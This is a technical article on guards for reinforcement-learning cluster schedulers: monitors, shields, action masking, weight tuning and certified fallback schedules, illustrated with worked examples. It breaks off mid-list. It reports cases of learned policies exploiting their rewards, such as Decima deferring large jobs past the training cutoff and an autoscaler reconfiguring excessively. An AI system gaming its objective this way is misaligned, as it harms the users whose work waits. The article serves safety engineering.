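# Runtime monitors and safety shields for cluster schedulers trained by reinforcement learning

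## How a cluster scheduler learns, and why it might need a guard

A cluster is a group of computers, from a few dozen to tens of thousands, that an operator runs as a single pool. People and programs send it jobs, such as a database query that takes seconds, an overnight report, or a web service that has to stay up for months. Most jobs break down into smaller tasks, each of which needs processor time and memory on some machine. When the machines are full, work waits in a queue. The cluster scheduler is the program that decides which jobs run on which machines, when, and with how many resources. Operators judge it partly by cost and partly by whether it meets a service-level objective (SLO), a stated performance target such as responding to 99% of requests within 200 milliseconds. Some papers use the term quality of service (QoS) instead.

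Most schedulers in use follow hand-written rules, or heuristics. For more than a decade, researchers have also trained schedulers by reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. Such a scheduler can outperform the heuristics on workloads like those it was trained on, but it can do much worse on unfamiliar ones. When it does, an engineer cannot find the reason by reading its neural network as she could by reading a rule. These problems have led to interest in guards, which are runtime mechanisms that monitor or override the learned scheduler.

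### What a scheduler decides

A cluster scheduler first decides whether to admit a job now, hold it back, or refuse it. It also decides the order in which waiting jobs run, where to place each one, and how many replicas (identical copies) of a service to run side by side, or how many workers to give a data-processing job. One program rarely makes all of these choices. Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running software on clusters, has one component for placement and another for the number of replicas, and both use heuristics that fit in a few lines.

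The placement component places pods, which are small bundles of software that run together on one machine. It filters out every machine that cannot meet the pod's needs, such as one with too little free memory. It then scores the remaining machines and picks the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie. If no machine passes the filter, the pod waits.

For the number of replicas, Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* uses a ratio, rounded up:

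$$\text{desired replicas} = \left\lceil \text{current replicas} \times \frac{\text{current metric}}{\text{target metric}} \right\rceil$$

With four replicas at 80% average processor use and a target of 50%, the rule gives 4 × 80/50 = 6.4, so seven replicas. The controller repeats this calculation every 15 seconds by default and does nothing if the ratio of actual to target use is within 10% of 1. Before it scales down, it takes the highest number of replicas it recommended in the last five minutes, so that a brief lull does not remove replicas that will soon be needed. If some replicas report no measurements, it assumes they are exactly at the target when it is about to scale down and idle when it is about to scale up, which makes either change smaller. A learned scheduler has none of these precautions unless training happens to produce them or somebody adds them.

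The oldest scheduling rule is first-in-first-out, the default in Spark, a popular data-processing system. Shortest-job-first favours small jobs, and fair sharing gives every job an equal share of the workers. In *Learning Scheduling Algorithms for Data Processing Clusters*, Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2019) found that on a real Spark cluster, shortest-job-first improved average completion time over first-in-first-out by a factor of 1.6, and fair sharing by a factor of 2.5. Shortest-job-first did less well because it assigned all the workers to one small job, which soon stopped benefiting from extra workers. Fair sharing with carefully tuned weights, which gave small jobs more than an equal share, improved average completion time by another 11%.

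Heuristics like these need little computation and are robust. But according to Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, they react to the present measurement, optimise one step at a time and need retuning by hand for each deployment. A learned scheduler's advantage over them depends on the traffic. In the simulations of *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), the Kubernetes replica rule cost less than every learned scheduler on all six kinds of load. But on bursty traffic it violated the SLO in 30 of 240 decision steps, while two of the learned schedulers averaged about 14 and 8 violations.

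Machine learning can also improve a scheduler without putting a neural network in charge. In *Learning to Score* (2026), reinforcement learning only tunes the weights in an existing scheduler's scoring functions, as an alternative to replacing the whole scheduler, which raises a safety question in production. Google went further by using a simple heuristic that an AI coding agent discovered. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Borg, the company's cluster manager, had by then run with this heuristic for over a year, and it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average. The company values the heuristic partly because people can read it, debug it and predict what it will do. Guards are meant for the harder case, in which the scheduler is a neural network that people can't read.

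### Reinforcement learning, with a queue as the example

Suppose a scheduler has three free machines and six jobs in the system. The state is what it observes, which here is the jobs, their sizes and the free machines. An action is starting a particular job. After each action, the scheduler receives a reward, a number that scores how things are going. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network in these schedulers, that maps the state to an action or to a probability for each possible action.

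If the aim is short completion times, a workable reward is a penalty for every job still in the system:

$$r_k = -(t_k - t_{k-1})\,J_k$$

Here $t_k - t_{k-1}$ is the time since the last action and $J_k$ is the number of jobs present during that time. Six jobs that sit in the system for ten seconds lower the reward by 60 points. By Little's law, a result from queueing theory, the average number of jobs in a system at a given arrival rate is proportional to the average time each one spends there, so a policy that keeps the count low also keeps completion times low.

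A reward covers only one step, so a scheduler can earn a good reward on that step by delaying problems until later. The value function is the expected total of future rewards from a given state, or from a given state and action, if the scheduler keeps following the same policy. A state with a long queue of large jobs has a low value even when the last second's penalty was small.

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process:

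$$\mathcal{M} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, P, r, \gamma), \qquad \text{find the policy } \pi \text{ that maximises } \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big]$$

$\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions. $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, $r$ is the reward, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy that is good for the $P$ and $r$ it was trained on is not guaranteed to be good on a cluster where either is different.

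### Decima

The standard historical example is Decima, the scheduler that Mao and colleagues built for Spark. A Spark job consists of stages, and a stage can start only when the stages it depends on have finished. Decima represents each job as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from each stage to the stages that need its output and never form a loop.

For each stage, the network takes five inputs: the number of tasks remaining, the average task duration, the number of executors (Spark's worker processes) busy on the stage, the number of free executors, and whether the free ones already belong to the job. A graph neural network then works backwards from each job's final stages and computes a short list of numbers for every stage, summarising that stage and the stages that depend on it. It also computes summaries for each job and for the whole cluster. The designers did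 not specify the contents of these summaries, which the network learns during training.

The output has two parts, a stage to run next and an upper limit on the number of executors for that stage's job. To choose the stage, the network gives each candidate $v$ a score $q_v$ and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(v) = \frac{\exp(q_v)}{\sum_{u} \exp(q_u)}$$

The sum runs only over stages that are ready to start, so Decima cannot pick one that isn't. It chooses the executor limit in the same way, and if executors are still free afterwards, it chooses again. The whole network has 12,736 parameters and needs less than 15 milliseconds per decision on average. The events that call for a decision usually come seconds apart, which leaves some time for a guard to work.

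Mao and colleagues tested Decima on a 25-node Spark cluster with batches of 20 database queries that it had not been trained on. Over 100 experiments, it improved average completion time by at least 21% over every heuristic, including a fair-sharing rule with weights tuned for each experiment. Khilji and colleagues could not reconstruct the 21% figure from the released code. When jobs arrived continuously and kept the cluster about 85% busy, the gain over the tuned rule was 29%, and in the busiest hours Decima finished jobs about twice as fast.

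### Training in a simulator and on the live system

Decima learned in a simulator over at least 50,000 rounds. In each round, the program ran the same sequence of job arrivals several times, and the policy made different random choices each time. The program compared the total reward that followed each action with the average at the same point across those runs, then adjusted the network to make actions with better-than-average results more likely. If the arrivals had differed between runs, a quiet spell would have looked like good scheduling.

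A scheduling policy's early mistakes do no harm in a simulator, but the policy also learns from whatever the simulator gets wrong. Mao and colleagues built their simulator carefully, and its job durations were on average within 5% of the real ones for jobs that ran alone and within 9% for jobs that shared the cluster. Moving an executor from one job to another takes two or three seconds on real Spark, and leaving even this short delay out of the simulator would produce a policy that moves executors too often.

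The alternative is to train on the live system. The policy then learns from the real cluster and can keep adapting as the cluster changes, but it has to explore, which means trying actions with unknown results on jobs that people are waiting for.

### Why a learned policy may misbehave in service

A trained scheduler can perform poorly when the load changes. Mao and colleagues trained one copy of Decima on jobs that arrived every 75 seconds on average and tested it on jobs that arrived every 45 seconds. Its average completion time was 105 seconds, compared with 91 seconds for the tuned heuristic and 65 for a copy trained at the test rate. Training on a mixture of rates that included the test rate reduced the time to 82 seconds, but this was only about a third of the improvement over the heuristic that the copy trained at the test rate achieved. A load outside the mixture would be a harder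 case, and the researchers warned that more drastic changes could occur.

Changed hardware can do more damage. In *The Importance of Generalizability in Machine Learning for Systems*, Gohil, Dev and colleagues trained six kinds of model on data from four server types in Google's fleet to predict how heavily a mix of jobs would use a machine's memory bandwidth. The best model's average error was 6.6% on those four types and 56% on a fifth type absent from its training data. These models don't schedule jobs, and they learned from labelled examples instead of rewards, so the result applies to reinforcement learning only by analogy. But a scheduler that relied on such a prediction would overfill some machines. A change in cluster size alone seems to do less harm. In a simulated test, a copy of Decima trained with a tenth of the executors took 630 seconds per job, against 610 for one trained at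 full size. Decima also learns quite different policies depending on whether moving an executor is slow or instant, so a software upgrade that changed that delay would presumably leave it with the wrong policy.

*Cloud-native and Distributed Systems for Efficient and Scalable Large Language Models* (2026) notes that in a real cloud, monitoring signals can arrive late, new replicas need time to warm up, and information about how the machines are connected may be incomplete. When signals are late, the policy acts on an outdated state. Late data can also affect heuristics. When Khilji and colleagues delayed the measurements by ten seconds in a simulation, a bare threshold rule swung between its minimum and maximum number of replicas, with repeated spikes to about three times the intended load. A controller built to the Kubernetes specification, with its five-minute window, stayed steady. The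 simple scheduler that a guard falls back on therefore also has to cope with late data.

A policy will neglect whatever its reward leaves out. Khilji and colleagues re-examined a learned autoscaler, a program that sets replica counts and machine sizes, whose scoring formula gave a weight of 0.90 to meeting the service target, 0.09 to resources and 0.01 to reconfigurations. It made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations in each test window, compared with 56 for a simple threshold rule, but the difference barely affected the overall score. Decima's designers found a subtler case. When training runs ended at a predictable time, the policy learned to put off large jobs until after the end, because it was not penalized for unfinished jobs. In service, where there is no end, some of those jobs waited indefinitely. The designers fixed this by ending each run at a random time, but they had to notice the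 problem first, and an average over finished jobs leaves out the ones that never finish.

Exploration on the live system adds another danger, because it requires the policy to try some bad actions. In the online training experiments of *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems* (2022), response times without safeguards could be ten times as long as the worst seen with them. In some runs without safeguards, the policy never learned. Its early mistakes made the queues grow, which kept pushing the system into new states, and the policy never spent long enough in any of them to learn how to shorten the queues.

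## What makes a scheduling decision exceptional, and where a guard can act

A scheduling decision can go wrong in several ways, so a guard that catches one kind of failure may miss another. The guard's target is the exceptional decision, which may do serious harm and is either far from what the policy normally does or made in conditions far from its training. Most of the difficulty comes from unusual decisions that are harmless and harmful decisions that are not unusual.

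### Five notions that need separate tests

So far, "state" has meant what the scheduler observes. In the definitions below, $s$ is the true state of the cluster and $o$ is the scheduler's observation of it, which may be out of date or incomplete. The policy chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$.

An *impossible action* is one that the cluster cannot carry out, such as placing a job on a full machine. Formally, an action $a$ is impossible in state $s$ if $a \notin \mathcal{A}(s)$, where $\mathcal{A}(s)$ is the set of actions that the cluster accepts in that state. The cluster's interface fixes each action's preconditions in advance, as Khilji and colleagues point out, so a guard can check them without training data. An action's later effects are harder to know because they depend on queues and other users' jobs. Impossible actions can be harmless. *Resource Management with Deep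 Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, an early learned scheduler in which choosing a job that does not fit merely ends the current time step.

An *unsafe action* leads to an unsafe state, perhaps much later. The operator sets a safety condition, such as a queue of at most 450 requests, and $U$ is the set of states that break it. The survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* defines the risk of an action as the lowest probability of reaching $U$ within $h$ steps that any later behaviour $\pi'$ could achieve:

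$$\rho_h(s,a) = \min_{\pi'} \Pr\big(\text{reach } U \text{ within } h \text{ steps} \mid s,\ a,\ \text{then } \pi'\big)$$

The action is unsafe if $\rho_h(s,a)$ exceeds a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Because of the minimum, an action counts as safe if the scheduler could still avoid a breach afterwards, even if this particular policy would not. The survey calls a state dangerous if it meets the safety condition for now but a later breach may be unavoidable.

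A *rare action* is one that the policy seldom takes. One test is whether $\pi(a \mid o) < \delta$, where $\delta$ is a threshold such as 0.01. This test is useless for a scheduler that always takes its most probable action, because with, say, ten actions available, that action has a probability of at least 0.1. For such a scheduler, rarity has to mean that this kind of action makes up a small share of past decisions.

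An *ordinary action on unfamiliar input* has a high $\pi(a \mid o)$, but the observation is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning unlike the training data $D$. The simplest test measures the distance to the nearest training observation:

$$\min_{o' \in D} \lVert o - o' \rVert > \tau$$

A scheduler trained with between 20 and 200 waiting jobs may well be right to send the next job to the shortest queue even when 900 are waiting. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, list several ways to define the unknown besides an observation outside the training range. A sequence of familiar observations can be new, such as processor use that jumps between 30% and 90% every second. The cluster's response to an action can also be new. The strictest definition counts everything that did not occur in training as unknown, which leaves the policy no room to generalise.

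An *uncertain decision* is one for which some uncertainty estimate is high. A common estimate is the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a \mid o)\log \pi(a \mid o)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely. If two identical machines are free and the policy gives each a probability of 0.5, the entropy is at its maximum for two options, but either choice is fine.

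### Four small cases

A scheduler can sometimes reduce the average time jobs take by leaving machines idle while a job waits. Suppose four machines are free and the waiting job needs one of them for 20 minutes. In one minute, a large job will arrive that needs all four for 10 minutes, and the cluster cannot interrupt a job once it starts. If the scheduler starts the waiting job now, the two jobs take 20 and 29 minutes, including time spent waiting, for an average of 24.5 minutes. If it keeps all four machines idle until the large job arrives, the large job takes 10 minutes and the other takes 31, for an average of 20.5 minutes. A policy that does this once in 200 decisions is taking a rare action that looks like a malfunction but is correct, provided the large job does arrive.

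Learned schedulers can learn to leave resources idle for later jobs. In simulations at 110% load, DeepRM held a job back despite having room for it in 23.4% of time steps. Almost all of these jobs were large, and the free space went to small jobs that arrived soon afterwards. Small jobs finished much faster than under the heuristics, which start any job that fits, but large jobs waited longer. *Improving Learning Based DAG Scheduling by Inserting Deliberate Idle Slots* (2021) likewise found that idle time before some jobs can reduce the average completion time. A detector based on how conventional schedulers behave would have raised an alarm in nearly a quarter of DeepRM's time steps at that load, even though idling was not rare for DeepRM.

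Suppose a scheduler's latest measurements are ten seconds old. They put machine A at 30% processor use and machine B at 55%, but A is now at 85%. A new job will add 30 percentage points, and the policy picks A with a probability of 0.97, having made thousands of similar choices in training. The job pushes demand on A to 115% of what the machine can supply and slows everything running there. On B, the total would have been 85%. Checks for unfamiliar inputs, rare actions or low confidence would all miss this error, because none of them measures the gap between the observation $o$ and the true state $s$.

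A routine scheduling decision can cause harm after a delay. Suppose a service receives 950 requests a second and can handle 1,000, and the scheduler cuts its capacity to 900 to save resources. The queue then grows by 50 requests a second. If the SLO allows a wait of half a second, responses stay on time for nine seconds, until the queue passes 450. If the scheduler restores the capacity at that moment but new replicas take 30 seconds to start, the queue reaches 1,950 before they are ready. It then shrinks by only 50 a second, so waits exceed the limit for 59 seconds in all.

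In *Sinan*, a paper on a cluster manager for services made of many small programs, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) call this the delayed queueing effect. In the example, once the cut is made, the breach is unavoidable unless the service turns requests away or traffic falls. The cut therefore leads straight into a dangerous state, although all the measurements are still good. Whether the formal definition catches this depends on the horizon $h$. With one-second steps, the cut passes the test at $h = 5$ and fails it at $h = 10$.

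According to *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025), a brief loss of capacity can leave a service stuck in a degraded state even after the capacity returns, because clients resend unanswered requests and the extra traffic keeps the service overloaded.

Changes that are safe individually can overload a service when combined. Suppose a service has ten replicas and needs seven to carry its load. The policy adjusts the memory of one replica every six seconds for ten minutes, making a hundred changes, and each change takes the replica out of service for 30 seconds while it restarts. A single change leaves nine replicas running, which is enough. But at this rate five replicas are restarting at any time, and the other five cannot carry the load. This behavior seems plausible, given that the learned autoscaler made roughly 1,500 reconfigurations per test window.

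Sensible commands can add up to a failure, as they did in one real incident, though the cluster manager involved was hand-written. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) analyses an internal report of the incident from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. Each active worker was supposed to send the manager a regular signal, or heartbeat. If a worker's heartbeats stopped, the manager put it to sleep and woke an idle one. After some workers crashed, the others became overloaded and missed their heartbeats. Sleep commands took effect at once, but waking a worker took longer, so by the time the new workers were up, the old ones were asleep and the new ones became overloaded too. The number of active workers kept swinging even after the crashed ones had recovered.

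### Rarity and harm

Deliberate idling is rare but correct, while the other three cases do harm through common actions on familiar inputs, so rarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for harm. The same is true of unfamiliar input. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a runtime monitor should be judged by the wrong outputs it catches, and that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs can pick the wrong one. Their evidence comes from standard datasets outside scheduling. In scheduling, Khilji and colleagues corrupted DeepRM's observations, which changed its preferred action in 69.8% of states, but DeepRM still outperformed a heuristic.

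Haider and colleagues found that conditions new to a policy can differ greatly in danger. They tested a simulated robot arm that had learned to move a box and succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts under training conditions. It still succeeded in 82 with a box 20 times heavier, but in only 14 with a box twice as large in each dimension. Three detectors were good at telling altered conditions from the original ones, with average scores of about 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, the detectors raised the alarm in time in 52% to 65% of the cases where stopping the robot could have prevented an accident, and they raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed no intervention.

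Those rates were measured on a robot arm and will not hold for a cluster, but the underlying problem will, because an input can be unfamiliar without being harmful. An alarm from such a detector means that the policy's test results may no longer apply. That justifies a more computationally intensive check on the decision, such as a forecast of the queue, but is a weak reason to overrule it. The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence that the decision is safe, as the stale reading shows.

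### Four points at which a guard can act

A guard can check the input before the policy uses it, the proposed action before the cluster carries it out, the resulting state, or the scheduler's behaviour over a longer period. The table shows how each check applies to the four cases.

| Case | Input | Proposed action | Resulting state | Behaviour over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle on purpose (no harm) | False alarm if the forecast is unfamiliar | False alarm if a rule forbids idling | No alarm | False alarm if idle time has a tight limit |
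| Stale reading | Catches it before the harm if readings carry a time | Catches it before the harm with a fresh reading | Catches it once the machine is overloaded | Catches only repeated errors, after the first harm |
| Delayed harm | Misses it | Catches it before the harm with a long enough forecast | Catches it after the cut, too late to prevent the breach | Catches it after the harm |
| Hundred rescalings | Misses it | Catches it only if the check counts restarting replicas | Catches it as capacity runs short | Catches it before the harm if the limit is low enough |

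*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026), which concerns camera-based aircraft landing, divides input checks into those for stated operating conditions, those for data unlike the training set, and those for inputs the model is likely to get wrong. For a scheduler, the operating conditions might be that there are between 20 and 200 jobs and that no reading is more than five seconds old. The age limit catches stale readings, which a detector of unfamiliar data would miss.

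A check on the proposed action is the last chance to prevent harm altogether. *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) describes such a check for a learned scheduler that runs neural networks on several chips. Some of the networks have hard deadlines, which they must never miss. Every five milliseconds, the scheduler proposes the next part of its schedule, and a test tries to certify that the hard deadlines will still be met. If the test fails, the system switches to a reference schedule that has already been certified. This was rarely necessary, but experiments without the check showed that the learned scheduler's usually good behaviour did not guarantee the deadlines.

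Preventing delayed harm requires a forecast, and forecasts become less accurate further into the future. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict a service's response times for each of the next five seconds and found that accuracy fell rapidly. Sinan therefore predicts response times only for the next step and, beyond that, only the probability of a QoS violation. *Scheduling Distributed Flexible Assembly Lines using Safe Reinforcement Learning with Soft Shielding* (2023) uses simulation for factory work, where late jobs result from long chains of decisions. Before acting, the program simulates the rest of the run several decisions deep, until no task is left, drawing each later action from the policy. This estimates what the policy would do, whereas $\rho_h$ assumes the safest possible behaviour from then on.

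That assumption can let the total risk exceed the operator's limit, as a thought experiment in the shielding survey shows. Suppose the operator accepts a 10% chance of failure over four steps, and a high-reward action carries a 6% risk each time. Taking it once is acceptable, but a shield that considers only future risk will allow it at every step, because the scheduler could always behave safely afterwards. A policy that takes it four times fails with a probability of $1 - 0.94^4$, or about 22%. (The percentages for the action are invented, but the structure is the survey's.) A shield that also counts past risks is harder to compute, and it blocks actions because of risks that have already passed without harm.

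Checks on the resulting state need only a measurement and a limit, not a forecast, but they can act too late. In the delayed-harm case, a stricter limit shortens the breach but cannot prevent it. If the guard reacts at a queue of 100 instead of 450, it orders new replicas after two seconds, and the breach lasts 45 seconds instead of 59.

A guard that tracks behaviour over time is the natural way to catch the hundred rescalings. A limit of three restarts in any 30 seconds keeps seven replicas running. To address the gaming platform's failure, Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a manager that issues the same kinds of command but delays each sleep command by more than a worker's wake-up time plus the heartbeat timeout. With a wake-up time of 60 seconds and a timeout of 10 seconds, the delay would have to exceed 70 seconds. They proved that the number of active workers then recovers, assuming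 the crashes stop, crashed workers return, and overload ends as soon as enough workers are active.

A guard can also learn which histories lead to violations. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) groups similar states and trains a model to estimate the probability of a violation from the groups a run has visited so far. On two standard reinforcement-learning problems, it predicted violations about halfway through the run. But it records only whether a run has visited each group, not the order or number of visits, so a hundred rescalings that cycle through the same few groups would leave the same record as a single cycle.

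### Monitor, shield and fallback switch

The point of intervention determines what information a guard has, but not how the guard responds. A monitor only raises an alarm. A shield blocks or replaces a single action, or gives the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, and the policy makes the next decision as usual. A fallback switch temporarily hands the cluster from the policy to a simpler, trusted scheduler.

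Papers do not always use these terms in the same way. The real-time scheduler's "fallback" replaces one part of the schedule and then lets the policy propose the next, so it works as a shield. SMARLA is a monitor, and it prevents nothing unless someone connects it to a mechanism that acts. Haider and colleagues call OOD detection useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe, but even a good fallback cannot prevent every accident. When the robot's box was moving, stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents, however early the alarm came.

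In the delayed-harm case, a monitor on response times alerts an engineer after nine seconds. A shield with a ten-second forecast rejects the cut, so there is nothing to repair. A fallback switch triggered by the breach leaves the fallback scheduler with a queue of 450 requests and a 30-second wait for new replicas, so even a perfect scheduler would miss the target for a while.

A switch also needs a rule for handing control back to the policy. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which trained a switch in a flight simulator, considered only recovery controllers that end the flight, so its switch needed no such rule. A cluster has to keep running, and a switch that returns control too early may put the policy straight back in the state it could not handle.

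## Fixed limits on what the scheduler may do

A guard that limits each decision separately never hands control of the cluster to another scheduler, so it needs no rule for returning control to the policy. Some of these limits need no forecast of future load, unlike shields that look several steps ahead. An operator can remove impossible actions from the policy's choices, narrow the range of decisions the policy makes, test each proposal against a schedule known to be safe, or cap the number of harmful actions.

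### Masking impossible actions

The policy's network gives each action $a$ a score $q_a$. Action masking sets the probability of every infeasible action to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi'(a \mid o) = \frac{m(a)\exp(q_a)}{\sum_{u} m(u)\exp(q_u)}$$

Here $m(a)$ is 1 if the action is feasible and 0 if it isn't. Decima uses a mask of this kind to restrict its choices to stages that are ready to start.

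Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 8 GB of memory, and the scheduler has three machines to choose from.

| Machine | Free cores | Free memory | Score | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 GB | 2 | 0.67 | 0 |
| B | 6 | 16 GB | 1 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| C | 8 | 12 GB | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The mask removes machine A because it has too few cores. The policy is still about 2.7 times as likely to choose B as C, so the mask doesn't change the relative probabilities of the feasible machines.

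In code, a mask usually replaces the score of an infeasible action with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000. If no machine can take the job, all the scores become equal and the scheduler picks an infeasible action at random. The list of actions must therefore include one that is always feasible, such as waiting.

Masking also changes what the policy learns. When training reinforces an action $a$, it changes each feasible action's score in proportion to

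$$\frac{\partial \log \pi'(a \mid o)}{\partial q_i} = \mathbb{1}[i = a] - \pi'(i \mid o)$$

where the first term is 1 for the chosen action and 0 for the others. If the policy chose B and the result was better than average, B's score rises in proportion to 0.27 and C's falls by the same amount. For A the gradient is zero, so nothing pushes its score of 2 down, although changes elsewhere in the network may shift it. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, proved that this is the correct gradient for the masked policy. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) points out a side effect: a feasible action with a poor result loses score, while an infeasible action loses nothing.

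A policy trained behind a mask still depends on it after training. Huang and Ontañón trained policies to harvest resources in a simple strategy game, on maps of four sizes. With the mask, the policies scored 40 on every map. When they removed the mask after training, the score fell to about 34 on the smallest map and 17 on the two largest. On one of those two, the policy tried to command an invalid unit about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps. In a cluster, a fault in the mask could likewise let through actions that the scheduler was never trained to avoid.

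The usual alternative to masking is to let the policy try impossible actions and penalise it for them. In the same game, a small penalty worked as well as the mask on the smallest map, but on the larger maps none of the penalties produced an average score above 1. A random choice of unit was valid 2 times in 16 on the smallest map and 2 times in 576 on the largest, so on larger maps the policy rarely did anything useful enough to learn from. A large cluster with only a few free machines would presumably cause the same problem.

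### What a capacity check covers

Capacity and placement rules are easy to put in a mask because they are already defined in the cluster's control interface. According to Kubernetes' *Scheduling, Preemption and Eviction*, an operator can mark a placement rule as required, which makes it a filter, or as preferred, in which case it only affects the scores. An anti-affinity rule, for example, keeps copies of the same service on different machines so that one hardware failure does not stop several of them.

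Whether a rule is required or only preferred matters for a learned scheduler too. Hamzeh (2026), in *Agentic-Kube*, tested a scheduler in which three learned components, for cost, fault tolerance and balance, vote on each placement. A mask removes machines with too little processor capacity or memory. It doesn't remove machines that already have a copy of the service, although the scheduler's inputs show which ones do and its reward penalises choosing them. On a real cluster of eight machines, no placement was rejected for lack of capacity, but 4.9% to 7.1% of pods landed on a machine that already had a copy of the same service.

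Neither figure isolates the effect of the mask. Kubernetes filters out unsuitable machines before Hamzeh's scheduler chooses one, so full machines would have been excluded anyway. The collision rates are also uncertain, because the paper's table gives the default Kubernetes scheduler a rate of 14.8% and one of its charts gives 5.3% for the same workload. The experiment does illustrate that a mask enforces only the rules it contains. Making anti-affinity a required rule would have prevented the collisions, but on eight machines the ninth copy of a service would then have had to wait.

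Passing the capacity check doesn't guarantee that a machine will have enough memory. As Kubernetes' *Resource Management for Pods and Containers* explains, the scheduler adds up the resources that pods request, not the resources they actually use. Four pods that each request 3 GB fit on a machine with 16 GB, because their requests total 12 GB. If each pod later uses 5 GB, which the rules may allow, they need 20 GB, and Kubernetes will probably evict at least one. The check can also be too strict, because it turns pods away from a nearly idle machine if earlier requests have claimed its capacity, but this leaves room in case use rises at the daily peak.

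A mask can also be out of date by the time the cluster carries out the action. If two separate schedulers see the same 4 free cores, both may send a 4-core job there. The Kubernetes project warns that separate schedulers can overcommit a machine this way and recommends giving each one its own pool of machines. An operator who tries out a learned scheduler alongside the default one would need to do the same.

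Even with perfect data, a series of feasible placements can leave a cluster unable to run the next job. Suppose a scheduler puts a 2-core job on each of three empty 8-core machines. The cluster still has 18 free cores, but a job that needs 8 cores on one machine has to wait. If the scheduler had put all three small jobs on one machine, the other two would have been free. *A Kubernetes Scheduler Plugin for Cluster-Wide Placement Optimisation* (2026) describes this as a weakness of the default Kubernetes scheduler, which places pods one at a time. A mask on single placements cannot prevent this problem, because whether the first three placements were bad depends on which job comes next. A mask also would not stop the cut in capacity that leads to a long queue, since the cluster can carry out that command at any time.

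### Tuning weights instead of placing jobs

An operator can also keep the existing scheduler in charge of placement and let the policy adjust only its settings. Schedulers like the one in Kubernetes rate each feasible machine $n$ with several scoring functions $f_k$ and add up the results:

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_k w_k f_k(n)$$

One function may give higher scores to machines with more free capacity, and another to machines that already hold the pod's container image, the package of software it needs to start. The weights $w_k$ are configuration settings, as Kubernetes' *Scheduling Framework* describes, so the policy can change them without changing the scheduler's code. The filters still run first, so no choice of weights can put a pod on a machine that fails them.

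The policy in *Learning to Score* sets the weights of eight such functions. It receives a coarse description of the cluster and its workload, the weights tried so far, and their results. *Learning to Score* omits finer details to stop the policy from memorising its training clusters. Each experiment allows five trials. The first uses fixed weights, and the policy chooses the weights for the other four. Its reward is the percentage by which the best trial improves on the first.

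The researchers tested the policy in a simulator of a service that runs short functions on request. The score combined execution time, waiting time and the share of requests that succeeded. On ten set-ups similar to those in training, the learned weights improved the score by 33% over fixed weights and by 20% over the best of three standard search methods. On ten unfamiliar set-ups, with larger clusters and new kinds of hardware, the gains were 20% and 6%. The policy therefore kept an advantage outside its training conditions, but most of its lead over ordinary search disappeared. (The abstract gives a single figure of 12% for the comparison with search.)

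These results don't measure the risk of bad weights. The fixed weights were always one of the five trials and only the best trial counted, so the reported score could not fall below that of the fixed weights. A bad trial does no harm in a simulator, but on a live cluster people's jobs would run under all five sets of weights, including the worst.

Oracle's *Node heating problem* describes harm that bad weights can cause. Oracle's application server runs as many pods with the same container image, and the Kubernetes scheduler gives substantial weight to machines that already hold that image. Many of the pods therefore end up on the same machine while other machines have spare capacity.

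Suppose machine A holds the image and has 20% of its capacity free, while machine B lacks the image and has 90% free. If holding the image adds 100 points and each percentage point of free capacity adds 1, A scores 120 and B scores 90. A scores at least 100 even when it is nearly full, so it receives every new pod until the filter rejects it. Doubling the weight on free capacity changes the scores to 140 and 180, and the next pod goes to B. Oracle's remedy is to load the image onto every machine in advance, which makes that part of the score equal everywhere.

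A policy that only tunes weights cannot cause impossible placements, but it can cause poor ones, and one bad set of weights affects every placement until the policy replaces it. An operator could limit each weight to a fixed range and turn the most important preferences, such as spreading copies of a service, into required rules. People can also read the weights and restore earlier ones.

### Certifying each proposal

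A guard can test a longer plan if the critical work and its maximum running time are known in advance. The scheduler in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* relies on this knowledge. Its jobs with hard deadlines recur at fixed intervals, and each step has a known worst-case running time on each chip. A program uses these figures to build a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline. Only the soft requests, which the system may delay or drop, arrive unpredictably.

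For each stretch of the schedule that the learned scheduler proposes, the guard sets a cut, which is a time on each chip when the reference schedule has no hard step in progress. It accepts the proposal if the proposal also has no hard step in progress at the cut and meets four conditions:

1. Each hard step before the cut runs on a suitable chip, without overlapping another step, and after the steps whose output it needs.
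2. If the last step of a hard job finishes before the cut, it meets the job's deadline.
3. Every hard step that the reference schedule finishes before the cut also finishes before the cut in the proposal.
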